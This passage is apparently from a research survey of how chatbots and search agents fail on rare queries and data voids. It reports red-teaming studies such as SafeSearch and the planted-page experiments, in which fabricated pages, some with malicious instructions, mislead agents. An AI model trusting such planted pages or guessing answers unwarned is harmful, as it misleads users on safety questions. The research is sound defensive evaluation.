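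Researchers in 2022 disagreed about how much larger models would help with rare facts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a benchmark of about 14,000 questions sorted by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 rarest, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15 percent right, one with 20 billion got 16 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-3 got 19 percent. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found that size did help with rare facts, but they estimated that BLOOM would need over a quintillion ($10^{18}$) parameters to match people. They extrapolated far beyond the models they had tested and assumed that only size would change.

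Models also differ in what they do when they don't know an answer. Sun and colleagues told models to answer "unsure" if they weren't confident, and recorded wrong answers separately from missing ones.

| Subjects | GPT-4: right | GPT-4: wrong | GPT-4: no answer | Llama 2: right | Llama 2: wrong | Llama 2: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% |
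| Middle | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% |
| Rare | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

GPT-4 declined to answer much more often as subjects became rarer, so it gave fewer wrong answers about rare subjects than about popular ones. Meta's Llama 2 hardly changed how often it declined, and its wrong answers increased. But declining more often didn't fully make up for GPT-4's lack of knowledge. Of the answers it did give, 37 percent were wrong for popular subjects and 46 percent for rare ones. In one case it attributed the 1996 novel *Choke*, by Stuart Woods, to Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known book with the same title.

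A newer test found a similar split. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured precision, the share of a model's statements that are correct, and recall, the share of the known facts that it produces, on 600 subjects grouped into three levels by how many facts the database Wikidata holds about each. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had lower recall for the rarest group than for the most popular (34 percent versus 47 percent) but higher precision (69 percent versus 62 percent). DeepSeek V3.2 got worse on both measures as subjects became rarer, with precision falling from 48 to 37 percent.

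These results complicate the theory that all safeguards weaken together on rare subjects. Models have less knowledge of rarer subjects, which is hard to prevent, but their rate of "I don't know" answers doesn't have to fall, and in some models it has risen.

### Finding a page about a rare subject

A chatbot can look up a fact it can't recall, but its search software may also do worse on rare subjects. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of finding passages in Wikipedia. Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. A dense retriever turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This lets it match synonyms, which keyword search can't.

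On a standard set of questions, the dense retriever put a passage with the answer among its top 20 results 80 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for keyword search. The researchers then wrote simple questions about people, places and works, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" On these, the dense retriever's success rate was only 50 percent, compared with 72 percent for keyword search. On birthplace questions, the figures were 25 and 75 percent. The dense retriever did well on subjects with many links in Wikipedia but quickly got worse as the number of links fell, while keyword search was much less sensitive to popularity.

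This seems to have happened because the retriever gave similar numbers to all passages about birthplaces, so it couldn't easily tell one little-known person from another. Training it on the birthplaces of other people raised its success rate on birthplace questions from 25 to 74 percent, but lowered it on the standard questions from 80 to 63 percent.

Retrievers have changed a good deal since 2021, but *With Argus Eyes* (2026) concludes that they still have systematic trouble with rare subjects. Giving a model a search tool therefore doesn't by itself close the gap between popular and rare subjects.

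Search nevertheless helps a lot with rare subjects. Mallen and colleagues gave models one retrieved paragraph from Wikipedia along with each question. On the 4,000 rarest questions, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and a retrieved paragraph did better than the far larger GPT-3 without one. Across all the questions, retrieval changed 17 percent of GPT-3's answers from wrong to right and 10 percent from right to wrong. In the cases where retrieval made the answer wrong, the paragraph contained the right answer only 14 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent overall. Evidently, an irrelevant paragraph could make GPT-3 miss a question it would otherwise have answered correctly.

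The harm fell mainly on popular subjects, which GPT-3 often knew already. Mallen and colleagues therefore had models search only when a subject's page views were below a threshold. Their best version reached 46.5 percent accuracy, 5.3 points above the best method that treated every question alike. *When to Retrieve* (2024) points out that this rule depends on PopQA's popularity scores, so it doesn't transfer to other sets of questions. The same rule made a small Llama 2 model search for nearly every question.

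Searching only for rare subjects is a sensible rule when the search covers Wikipedia, but on the open web a chatbot following it would run searches for exactly the questions where source-quality safeguards are weakest. Better retrieval wouldn't help, because a retriever that is excellent at matching rare names would score well on these benchmarks and also find the Ulvexa pages every time.

Rare questions are no longer harder for a model once it has a good passage. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, the models did better on rare questions than on common ones. People also did better on the rare questions, perhaps because questions about rare subjects tend to ask for simple facts.

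More recent work on search agents, which are models that search repeatedly before answering, also suggests that finding the right page is the main difficulty. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared several agents and found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of the known right pages an agent found, but only 0.16 with the amount of text it had collected by the end.

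*Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) reports accuracy by subject popularity for a system that answers questions about pictures by searching Wikipedia and its database instead of the web. Accuracy was 74 percent for subjects with over 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month and 41 percent for those with fewer than 100. A second system fell from 71 to 40 percent. The paper attributes the declines to gaps in the collection because both systems declined by about the same amount, but they could also share a weakness in how they search.

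A hand check of 1,200 failures supports both explanations. In 26 percent of them, the subject was missing from the collection. In another 12 percent, it was there but the system didn't find it. The system found the right material and still gave a wrong answer in only 8 percent. The appendix contains leftover replies to reviewers, so the paper may be an unfinished draft, and these numbers deserve less weight than those from the older benchmarks.

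### How often current models guess

When a chatbot doesn't know the answer and can't find a good page, the best it can do is say so. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often models do this without a search tool. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test. Software wrote 6,000 difficult questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The instructions tell each model that no answer is better than a wrong one.

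The company's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't get fully right. If $i$ is the number of wrong answers, $p$ the number of partly correct ones and $a$ the number of questions left unanswered, it is:

$$\frac{i}{i+p+a}$$

A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and leaves 30 unanswered has a rate of 10 out of 40, or 25 percent. This is close to a guess rate, because it measures how often a model tries to answer when it doesn't know. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong.

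Current models differ widely in how often they guess. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the rate in late October was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports higher rates for OpenAI's next models, with 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol.

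In the table below, the more accurate of the four models guess more often. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also gives each model a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The share of wrong answers, Opus 5.5's accuracy and Fable 5.1's guess rate are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Guess rate | Net score |
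|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |

Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same net score, but Fable 5.1 gives 20 more right answers per 100 questions and about ten times as many wrong ones. Someone who will check the answer might prefer Fable 5.1, while a parent asking about a medicine would probably be better off with Argon.

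These rates aren't comparable with those from 2025, when GPT-5's was 81 percent. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, and the current version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

The test groups its questions by field and doesn't measure how popular their subjects are. Few people ask about the heating value of coal coke, and many of the other questions are probably rare too, but each has an authoritative source. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model that can recognize gaps in its knowledge will also be better at deciding when to search. That seems likely, but a model that rarely guesses from memory could still accept whatever is on the first page it finds, which a test without search can't detect.

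### Accuracy and source safety

Benchmarks of this kind exclude data voids because every question needs a known answer. Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question with no relevant training documents, assuming the count was a mistake. Sciavolino and colleagues used only facts supported by a sentence in Wikipedia. Jackson and colleagues started from authoritative publications. None of these benchmarks could have included a question about whether Ulvexa is safe for children, because no reliable page answers it. Audits that take false claims from fact-checkers' files have a similar bias.

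The collections that models searched were also unusually clean. Wikipedia contains errors, but few of its articles are hoaxes or advertisements, so $B$, the number of unreliable pages, is close to zero. These benchmarks therefore barely test source-quality safeguards. When accuracy is lower for less popular subjects, the likely causes are poor memory and poor retrieval.

Some standard measures don't make sense in a data void. Retrieval recall, which closely tracked accuracy among search agents, is the number of right pages found divided by the number that exist. If none exist, recall is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

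A correct answer can also come from a bad source. Suppose a chatbot takes a little-known singer's birthplace from a site that copies text from other sites, and the birthplace happens to be right. An accuracy benchmark would give it full marks. Another chatbot might find only that site, reject it, and tell the user it couldn't confirm the answer. Most benchmarks would give it no credit, although rejecting such sites would protect the user when they were wrong.

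*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests how search agents handle unreliable sources. The researchers observe that three common benchmarks for these agents, GAIA, SimpleQA and BrowseComp, measure accuracy and task performance, not safety. Their test has 300 cases, 60 for each of five types of risk, including misinformation, hidden advertising and malicious instructions on a page. In each case, an agent receives an ordinary question and real search results, plus one unreliable page written by a language model. The researchers add this page only to the first search, so an agent that keeps looking has a chance to discount it.

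They tested 17 models in three kinds of search agent. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model released in 2025, did worst, giving the unsafe answer in 90.5 percent of trials in a setup that searched the user's exact words and gave the model the results. Agents based on GPT-5 did much better without becoming less helpful. Of the five risks, misinformation that was hard to verify caused the most trouble, which fits the idea that models are vulnerable when they have little to check a page against.

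Dong and colleagues kept a case only if the added page had misled a trial agent that behaved safely without it. This favored cases in which the bad page works, so the 90.5 percent doesn't measure how often a bad page will mislead an agent in ordinary use. They also couldn't test finished products such as ChatGPT, because they needed to alter the search results. All the cases concern events after the models' training, so the models had little background knowledge to rely on.

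Dong and colleagues came closest to studying rarity in a smaller test of 1,000 long-tail health questions without settled answers. They chose these questions because they were more likely to bring up low-quality sites, and put them to a small open model with and without search. Search changed the model's yes-or-no answer to 46 of them, and the new answers were often more accepting of risky or unproven treatments. The comparison shows the effect of search but not of rarity, because all the questions were long-tail.

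Luo and colleagues (2025) studied AI search engines as complete systems in *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, which they describe as the first work to quantify how these engines quote malicious content and links. According to Dong and colleagues, Luo's team chose queries likely to bring up such material, whereas *SafeSearch* uses ordinary questions and adds the bad page. Choosing risky queries is a good way to find failures, but the resulting failure rate depends on which queries were chosen, so it doesn't estimate the rate for rare queries in general.

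Both papers cite a developer who lost about $2,500 in November 2024 after using code from ChatGPT's search. The code came from a fraudulent page on GitHub, a large, respected site where programmers share their work. This can happen even when a programming question isn't obscure, and a site-wide rating of GitHub wouldn't have flagged the page.

Researchers could combine the two kinds of test fairly easily. Dong and colleagues left the real search results in place, so the number of good pages alongside the bad one must have varied from case to case. Sorting the cases by that number would show whether agents give in more often when good pages are scarce.

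## Tests of countermeasures for sparse queries

Some countermeasures can't help with a rare query because nothing triggers them. A fact-checker has to hear about Ulvexa before writing about it, and may never learn that a few parents are asking a chatbot about the supplement. Software can apply other countermeasures to any query, such as telling the user when all the sources seem to come from one company.

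| Remedy | What triggers it | Can it reach a topic nobody has noticed? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the answer | Few or weak sources | Yes |
| Declining to answer | Sources that don't answer the question | Yes |
| Requiring independent sources | Too few of them | Yes |
| Using only rated sites | Any site without a good rating | Yes |
| Filtering suspicious pages | How a page or its address looks | Yes, if the page looks suspicious |
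| Publishing a fact-check | A person noticing the claim | No |
| Publishing reliable pages | Usually a person noticing the gap | Rarely |

Researchers have tested several of these remedies, but seldom on real data voids.

### Warnings in the answer

An answer can include weakly supported information and warn the reader that the support is weak. Guerra and colleagues looked for such warnings in the 149 answers that had used or cited their planted pages. They counted any expression of doubt about the claim, such as "unverified" or a remark that mainstream outlets didn't confirm it. Each claim came from a single invented page, so every answer should have had a warning, but only 40 (26.8 percent) did.

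The way people asked made a difference. Each row below covers 168 answers, and the last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Tone of the question | Answers using or citing the page | Of these, with a warning | Used or cited without a warning, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50 | 16% | 25% |
| Excited | 55 | 25% | 24% |
| Skeptical | 44 | 41% | 15% |

Skeptical wording had no reliable effect on whether the planted page appeared, but it made warnings more likely. Skeptical questions therefore got an unqualified false claim in about 15 percent of answers, compared with 25 percent for neutral questions. That reduction is useful, but a parent who has just read a glowing recommendation on a forum is unlikely to ask skeptically. Even when the question was skeptical, most answers that used or cited the page included no warning.

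Telling the chatbots to prioritize recent discussions didn't help. The planted page appeared in 34 percent of their answers, compared with 31 percent for neutral questions, though the difference could be due to chance.

Developers can try to build skepticism into a search agent's instructions. Dong and colleagues added a reminder that some websites might be unreliable, but it had little effect. A more specific instruction worked better in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026), which tested an assistant that answers questions about dangerous weather. Without official alert data, the assistant described conditions as calm in 37.7 percent of cases with an active alert. Supplying the data removed this error, but one version then raised alarms on quiet days. Adding a sentence on how to treat an empty result helped significantly when the rest of the instructions were sparse,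 but made almost no difference when they were already detailed.

If the weather service lists no alerts, there probably aren't any, but a web search that finds no safety information about a supplement doesn't show that the supplement is safe. A web-searching chatbot would need an instruction that makes this distinction.

Search engines can also show warnings when good sources are scarce. Google had a low-quality banner, which it seems to have dropped in 2024. According to Google's *Reliable results on Search*, the banner could appear when the company's systems found fewer signs of reliability, such as links from prominent sites. An honest new website lacks those links too, so it could set off the same warning as the Ulvexa pages. General warnings can also lower people's trust in accurate results.

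### Declining when the evidence is insufficient

A chatbot could refuse to answer when its search turns up nothing useful. Developers have instead been making chatbots refuse less often, and refusals had disappeared from NewsGuard's audits by August 2025.

Many search tools always return a fixed number of passages, even if none contains the answer, so the model has to notice the gap itself. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, gave 12 open models 300 questions with passages that answered them and 300 with passages that didn't. They told the models to reply "unanswerable" when the passages didn't contain the answer. Depending on the model, 40 to 99 percent of those questions still got an answer. Some models also refused up to 30 percent of the questions they could have answered. All 12 were fairly small, so leading chatbots may do better.

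Loosely related passages can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which wrong answers rose from 10.2 percent with no passages to 66.1 percent with passages that held too little information to answer the question. A rare query may well return such passages, such as pages that mention the right town but not its library.

Chen and colleagues built a separate program, RINSE, that evaluates the passages before the chatbot writes anything. It combines three checks: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any of them contains something that looks like an answer, and whether a small language model, given all the passages together, classifies them as sufficient. For example, if someone asks when the director of *Parasite* was born, a passage that only names the director is relevant but insufficient.

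Given one sufficient and one insufficient set of passages, RINSE scored the sufficient set higher 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 78 percent. Some of the gap may be because Luna gave yes-or-no verdicts, which often tied, and each tie counted as half a success.

RINSE was less impressive as a filter in front of the 12 models. It cut the average share of insufficient questions they answered from 63.6 to 51.1 percent, but it also cut the share of sufficient questions they answered from 86.1 to 78.3 percent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often evidence is lacking. If a share $r$ of all questions have insufficient passages, the filter stops more unsupported answers than supported ones when:

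$$12.5r > 7.8(1-r)$$

The filter stops more unsupported answers than supported ones when $r$, the share of questions that lack evidence, is above about 38 percent. If 10 of every 100 questions lack evidence, the filter stops about one unsupported answer and seven supported ones. If 70 lack evidence, it stops about nine unsupported answers and two supported ones. A developer who thinks letting an unsupported answer through is as bad as stopping a supported one might therefore use such a filter for rare queries but not for common ones.

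*EidosDoc* (2026) reports much better results for a system that searches a fixed collection of documents. If the system finds nothing, it replies "Not enough information" without consulting the language model. If it finds only weak evidence, it either does the same or lets the model decide, depending on the mode. It refused 98 percent of unanswerable questions in the stricter mode and 94 percent when the model could decide. However, a system that refused every question would score 100 percent on this measure, so the number of good answers lost matters just as much.

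These checks test whether the sources answer the question, not whether they are reliable. A page stating that Ulvexa is safe from the age of two would pass easily. For example, one of Chen and colleagues' test sets consists of invented news articles about fictional events, and RINSE still did fairly well at identifying which sets of articles contained the answer.

### Filtering pages and searching again

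Another approach is to filter the search results by inspecting the pages themselves. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini remove unreliable pages before they reached an agent. It caught only 44.2 percent of the bad pages, but this roughly halved the number of unsafe answers. The filter worked better than the reminder, even though the same model often relied on bad pages when it wrote the answer itself. A separate checking step therefore seems better than telling one model to be careful while it does everything else.

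The filter mostly caught pages that were barely disguised. Guerra and colleagues expect filters to perform poorly in data voids because a planted page can look like any other page.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, the first version of their study of unsafe AI search, tested a stronger filter on 70 answers that cited malicious websites, taken from seven AI search products. Instructions alone left 64 of the answers at high risk. An agent that could also run a detector on each web address left 12.

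The agent wrongly flagged 368 of 1,069 links, or 34 percent. The paper reports this as the error rate for harmless links, but 1,069 is the total number of links, so the rate for harmless ones must be higher. Losing a third of the links would do more harm on a rare subject, where the filter might remove the only good page, than on a common one, where a reader could still have plenty left.

Luo and colleagues also trained their detector on phishing sites, which steal passwords or money by posing as legitimate ones. In one successful case, a user wanted to download the messaging app LINE, and the agent replaced a malicious link with links to the official app stores. The parent asking about Ulvexa has no official page to use instead, and the promoters' site can mislead without being a phishing site.

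Agents can also protect themselves by searching more than once. In Dong and colleagues' trials with hard-to-verify misinformation, GPT-5 gave unsafe answers 35.6 percent of the time when it received one set of results, and 8.3 percent when it could run its own searches. But only the first search included the bad page, and later searches returned only real results. In a data void, a second search would probably find the same promoters.

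Dong and colleagues also found that agents failed more often when they received fewer search results, presumably because the bad page then made up more of what they read. This is some evidence that a shortage of results itself makes chatbots worse at judging sources, although the agents always received real pages along with the bad one.

### Requiring independent sources

One possible countermeasure is to have a chatbot state a claim as fact only if two independent sources support it. Suppose one page in five about a subject is wrong. If two authors checked the facts separately, both are wrong only 4 percent of the time ($0.2^2$), but if the second author copied the first, the chance of error remains 20 percent.

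Software can count websites much more easily than it can establish who wrote them. A rule requiring support from two websites would accept a claim that a promoter posted on three domains registered in an afternoon. It would reject a county historical society's account of a demolished church if the account appeared only on the society's own website.

As an invented example of how this could fail badly, suppose that of 100 rare questions, 70 have one honest page, 10 have several, and 20 have only promoters' pages. Suppose also that half of those promoters run more than one site.

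| | Answers from honest pages | Answers from promoters | Promoters' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Two websites required | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The rule halves the number of bad answers but eliminates seven-eighths of the good ones, so the remaining answers are less trustworthy on average. With a perfect test of independence, the rule would block every promoter, but the chatbot would still decline the 70 questions that have only one honest page.

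Guerra and colleagues expect that a campaign could make a claim look corroborated by publishing several pages on one subject. Honest publishers can create the same appearance when news sites reprint one agency story or directories copy one another. Shared titles and coordinated posting times can expose a large network such as the one Tang and colleagues mapped, but two carefully written pages would show few such signs.

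The chatbot could say that its only source on the church is the historical society, which would deprive users of much less information than declining to answer. Guerra and colleagues favor flagging thinly supported claims in this way. They warn that niche, minority and emerging views can resemble planted disinformation, and that telling them apart may ultimately need human judgment.

### Allowing only rated sites

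A rule that admitted only well-rated sites would probably have stopped most of the pages Guerra and colleagues planted, because they published them on small or new sites that raters were unlikely to have covered. The rule would also exclude many honest publishers.

Penalizing unrated sources would hurt new publishers first. A local newspaper launched last month has no rating, although it might have the earliest accurate report of a fire in its town. A village council could wait much longer for a rating, or never get one, even though it may be the best source on its own road closures.

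Sites in minority languages are also harder to rate, because raters have to be able to read them. In the Amharic and Tigrinya health searches, YouTube had verified none of the creators whose videos the researchers checked, so a rule that allowed only verified doctors would have removed the real doctors' videos along with the miracle cures.

A filter that keeps only well-rated sites does the most damage when a query has few reliable results. Suppose well-rated sites hold 60 percent of the reliable pages on a common subject. If a query matches 180 reliable pages, the filter would keep 108 of them, and few users would notice the loss. If well-rated sites hold 5 percent of the reliable pages on local history, the filter would remove a query's only reliable page 19 times out of 20.

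Large publishers don't necessarily fill these gaps. *Datavoidant* (Flores Saviaga, Feng and Savage, 2022) describes how, before the 2020 US election, large newsrooms responded to disinformation aimed at Latino, Black and Native American communities. The newsrooms relied on their assumptions about what mattered to these communities instead of finding out. Independent journalists covered more of what people wanted to know, often by posting in Facebook groups. A rule based on site ratings would favor the newsrooms and might exclude the journalists.

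### Filling the void

Publishing a reliable page is the only remedy here that gives searchers the missing information. It raises $G$, the number of reliable pages, but somebody usually has to notice the gap first. The page can be a fact-check, and fact-checks seem to make chatbots more likely to reject a falsehood. But Flores Saviaga and colleagues point out that debunking a claim can spread it further. For example, many parents might first hear of Ulvexa from a fact-check.

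Datavoidant helps journalists find gaps in coverage worth filling. Journalists choose the Facebook pages and groups to monitor, as well as topics and keywords. The software sorts the posts by topic and political leaning, and its charts show which topics get little coverage and from whom. Journalists can then discuss the gaps and write an article together.

The researchers tested the tool with 22 independent journalists, who worked in pairs during one-hour sessions. On average, 72 percent of them correctly identified all the gaps in a given task. Some probably missed gaps because they stopped after the first one they saw. Participants wrote articles averaging 144 words, and most found the tool easy to use.

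This test measured usability, so it doesn't show whether such articles would reach anyone searching for the subject. It also had no comparison group using ordinary methods. Since the journalists supply the topics, the tool can only find gaps in coverage of subjects they think to enter. It also measures gaps by what people post on Facebook, which may differ from what a search engine finds.

Getting a new page published is only part of the work, because it also has to rank well. Mannino and colleagues measured this for Nellie Ohr, whose husband was involved in the investigation of Donald Trump's links with Russia. In 2017, conspiracy theorists began using her name to discredit the investigation, and there was little else about her online. The researchers reconstructed past results by running searches with different end dates, then added up each side's inverse ranks:

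$$E = \sum \frac{1}{\text{rank}}$$

If false pages hold first and fourth place, their score is $1 + 1/4 = 1.25$. Accurate pages in second, third and fifth place score about 1.03, so one top result can outweigh several lower ones.

The conspiracy theorists' pages dominated at first. The accurate pages scored highest during a peak in searches, when major news outlets were debunking the story. The rankings took about two years to settle, and for most of that time, someone who looked up her name could have found either version on top. The exact timing is uncertain because searches with a past end date only approximate what people saw then.

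Mannino and colleagues also simulated the contest as a game. On each turn, one side adds a false page and the other adds an accurate one, with Wikipedia standing in for the web. An aggressive strategy, in which the accurate side uses its most relevant and influential pages first, outperformed random selection 95 percent of the time. However, a side could improve its score this way and still have its pages rank below the false ones. For defenders with small budgets, the researchers recommend a strategy that also takes cost into account.

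The aggressive strategy requires access to influential pages, which a fact-checker working alone may not have. Mannino and colleagues suggest forming groups, linking to one another's pages and seeking support from prominent sites. A promoter's network might do much the same, so search engines that penalize coordinated linking could penalize the defenders too. In the game, both sides also know the keywords from the start, but for Ulvexa only the promoters would know them at first.

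Complete official registers are a partial exception, because their publishers don't have to anticipate each question. If a country required every supplement to be registered and published the full list, the parent could learn something from Ulvexa's absence, much as people can from an empty list of weather alerts. But the chatbot would still have to check the register, and many obscure subjects don't have one.

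## How an evaluation should sample obscure queries

NPR and NewsGuard tested AI search tools with 30 questions about foreign propaganda. NPR reported that a Google spokesperson called the questions "rare" and not representative of normal use, and that DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint.

Google has answered other tests in the same way. In July 2026, the nonprofit Common Sense Media called the AI features in Google Search an "unacceptable risk" for children. McNeal (2026), in *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*, quotes Google's reply that the test used "contrived queries that don't reflect how people use Search". Earlier that year, the startup Oumi had tested Google's AI summaries on 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark built by OpenAI, and found them right about nine times in ten. A Google spokesperson said the study "doesn't reflect what people are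 actually searching on Google", according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*

The objection is fair when someone uses such a test to estimate how often ordinary searches go wrong. The article about Oumi's test does this, combining the error rate with Google's 5 trillion searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That total assumes every search produces an AI summary and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. But Xu and colleagues found that most one-word queries don't produce a summary.

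NPR made no such estimate. It tested what the tools do when someone looks up a false story, and its results are useful for that even if such searches are rare. Taken literally, Google's objection would also rule out any test of long-tail queries, since each of them is rare. Knowing how many searches resemble NPR's questions would be more useful, but only companies with search logs can find out.

### What the failure rate should describe

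An evaluator might want to know how often typical searches fail, what share of distinct questions fail, or how much harm the failures do. The same test results can give very different answers depending on which of these the evaluator measures.

Suppose an evaluator divides queries into three groups, called strata, and samples and reports on each separately. Each stratum's traffic weight is its share of all searches. An answer counts as a failure if it presents an unreliable claim without a warning. The numbers in this example are invented.

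| Stratum | Traffic weight | Failure rate | Failures per 1,000 searches | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 60% | 0.5% | 3 | 12% |
| Middle | 25% | 2% | 5 | 19% |
| Rare | 15% | 12% | 18 | 69% |

For typical searches, the evaluator multiplies each stratum's failure rate $p_h$ by its traffic weight $W_h$ and adds the results:

$$P = \sum_h W_h p_h = 0.60(0.005) + 0.25(0.02) + 0.15(0.12) = 0.026$$

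The overall failure rate is 2.6 percent. Rare queries make up 15 percent of searches but account for 69 percent of failures. Testing only common queries would give a failure rate of 0.5 percent, about a fifth of the overall rate, while testing only rare queries would give 12 percent. Each figure would be correct for the queries tested but badly wrong for search as a whole.

The failure rate for distinct questions counts each question once, however many people ask it. If the common, middle and rare strata contained 1, 9 and 90 percent of distinct questions, this rate would be 11 percent. Real search data are about this skewed toward rare queries. When Google first offered search data to its European competitors, it left out queries that fewer than 30 signed-in users had entered in identical words over 13 months. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that this rule and a second privacy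 threshold removed 90 to 100 percent of distinct queries but only 30 to 40 percent of search volume. It also reported an outside estimate that they removed over 99 percent of distinct queries and about 42 percent of volume.

Google's figure for policy violations in AI summaries, fewer than one in 7 million "unique queries", is also based on distinct questions. Converting it into a share of searches requires knowing how often people entered the queries that produced the violations.

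For expected harm, the evaluator also multiplies each stratum by $h_h$, the average harm that one failure does:

$$H = \sum_h W_h p_h h_h$$

Many rare queries concern trivial subjects, so a failure on one might do less harm on average. If it did half as much harm as a failure elsewhere, the rare stratum would still account for 53 percent of the total. But the harm varies widely between queries. A wrong answer about Ulvexa could injure a child, unlike one about a hot dog contest, so an evaluator who cares about harm should sample health and safety questions separately.

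Weighting queries by traffic suits a company that wants to know how its product performs for most users. Counting each distinct question once is better for finding weaknesses. A regulator would probably care most about harm, but harm weights depend on judgment, and people may reasonably disagree about them. Weights based on past searches miss questions that are about to become popular, such as the one about eating rocks.

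### Separating rare questions from thinly covered ones

An evaluation should sample queries from each combination of search frequency and supply of reliable pages. Grouping queries by frequency alone would put an unusual question about vitamin D with a question about Ulvexa. Few people ask either, but only the vitamin D question has plenty of reliable pages. If the rare group had a high failure rate, nobody could tell whether the cause was the rarity of the queries or the shortage of reliable pages.

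| | Many reliable pages | A few | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often asked | Do vaccines cause autism? | A common illness, asked about in Amharic | Who carried out a shooting an hour ago? |
| Rarely asked | An unusual question about vitamin D | When does a small town's library open? | Is Ulvexa safe for my child? |

This grid could show whether failures depend more on demand or supply. If supply matters more, the failure rate should rise from left to right in both rows. If demand matters more, the bottom row should have the higher failure rate in every column. The last column needs its own scoring rule, because the right response when no reliable page exists is to say so or decline to answer.

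Page views and similar measures can help sort questions by popularity, but measuring how many reliable sources exist for each question takes more work. Two people could search several engines for each question and count the reliable, independent pages that answer it. They should do this before seeing any answers from the product under test, so that a bad answer doesn't influence their count.

The rule for counting relevant results also has to be strict. NPR treated search results as relevant if they gave broader context about the people or events involved, which was reasonable for judging whether a results page challenged a false story. But a rule like this would count a government page about supplements in general, even though a parent couldn't learn from it whether Ulvexa is safe.

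Guerra and colleagues used a quicker check. They asked ChatGPT for everything it could find about a subject and treated the subject as a possible void if the chatbot searched the web and found little or nothing. ChatGPT was also one of the three chatbots they later tested, so the check may have favored subjects on which its search was weak. Liu and colleagues' measure of prior coverage has the same drawback.

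A question can also be obscure in a third way, when fact-checkers haven't examined it or raters haven't rated the sites in its results. Adding this to the grid would double the number of cells and leave many with too few questions. The evaluator can instead record whether each question has a published fact-check and how many of the sites in its results have ratings, and compare the groups afterward.

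### Where to find rare queries

No single source of queries covers the whole grid.

| Source | What it offers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs | Real questions and traffic weights | Most of the tail, in the versions outsiders can get |
| Search directives | Phrases that people urge others to search for | Most questions that people think up themselves |
| Little-known names from a database | A random sample with recorded answers | Subjects with no reliable record |
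| Unusual wordings of common questions | A direct test of wording | Rare subjects |
| Invented terms | Claims that are certain to be false | Questions that people already ask |

Search logs would be the best source of obscure queries, but privacy rules remove the rare ones. In July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to share much more of its search data. The new dataset will still omit very long queries and those with rare terms, such as full names, usernames and passwords, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. PPC Land reports that a word counts as rare if fewer than 50 people have used it, so a newly invented name such as Ulvexa would be excluded.

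Academic auditors couldn't use the data anyway, because recipients have to run a search engine, may use the data only to improve it, and can't pass the data on. Google has also appealed the order, objecting that it would have to share people's search histories "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

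Google could largely settle the argument about representative queries without releasing any queries. It could draw a random sample from its logs, have independent reviewers judge the answers under a confidentiality agreement, and publish only each stratum's failure rate and share of traffic. Google tested its AI summaries on "samples of typical user queries" before launching them, but its 2024 announcement didn't give separate results for common and rare queries.

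An evaluator without logs can still build a balanced set of questions to compare products. Liu and colleagues divided their 120 questions evenly among products, technical documentation, news, and experience or opinion, and said the mix wasn't meant to match real traffic. This approach is sound as long as nobody presents the average as the failure rate for ordinary searches.

Search directives are good for finding phrases that someone is promoting. The large collection that Robertson and colleagues used included only directives shared as links, not those written in a post or shown in an image. It also included searches meant for engines other than Google. More fundamentally, the number of accounts sharing a link doesn't show how many people ran the search, so directives can't be used to weight queries by traffic.

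Databases are a better source of questions on topics that nobody is promoting. An evaluator could pick 200 villages at random from a national register and ask when each one's library opens. The answers wouldn't need to be on the web, as they do for most benchmarks, because the evaluator could telephone the library. The drawback is that perhaps nobody has ever asked about some of the villages.

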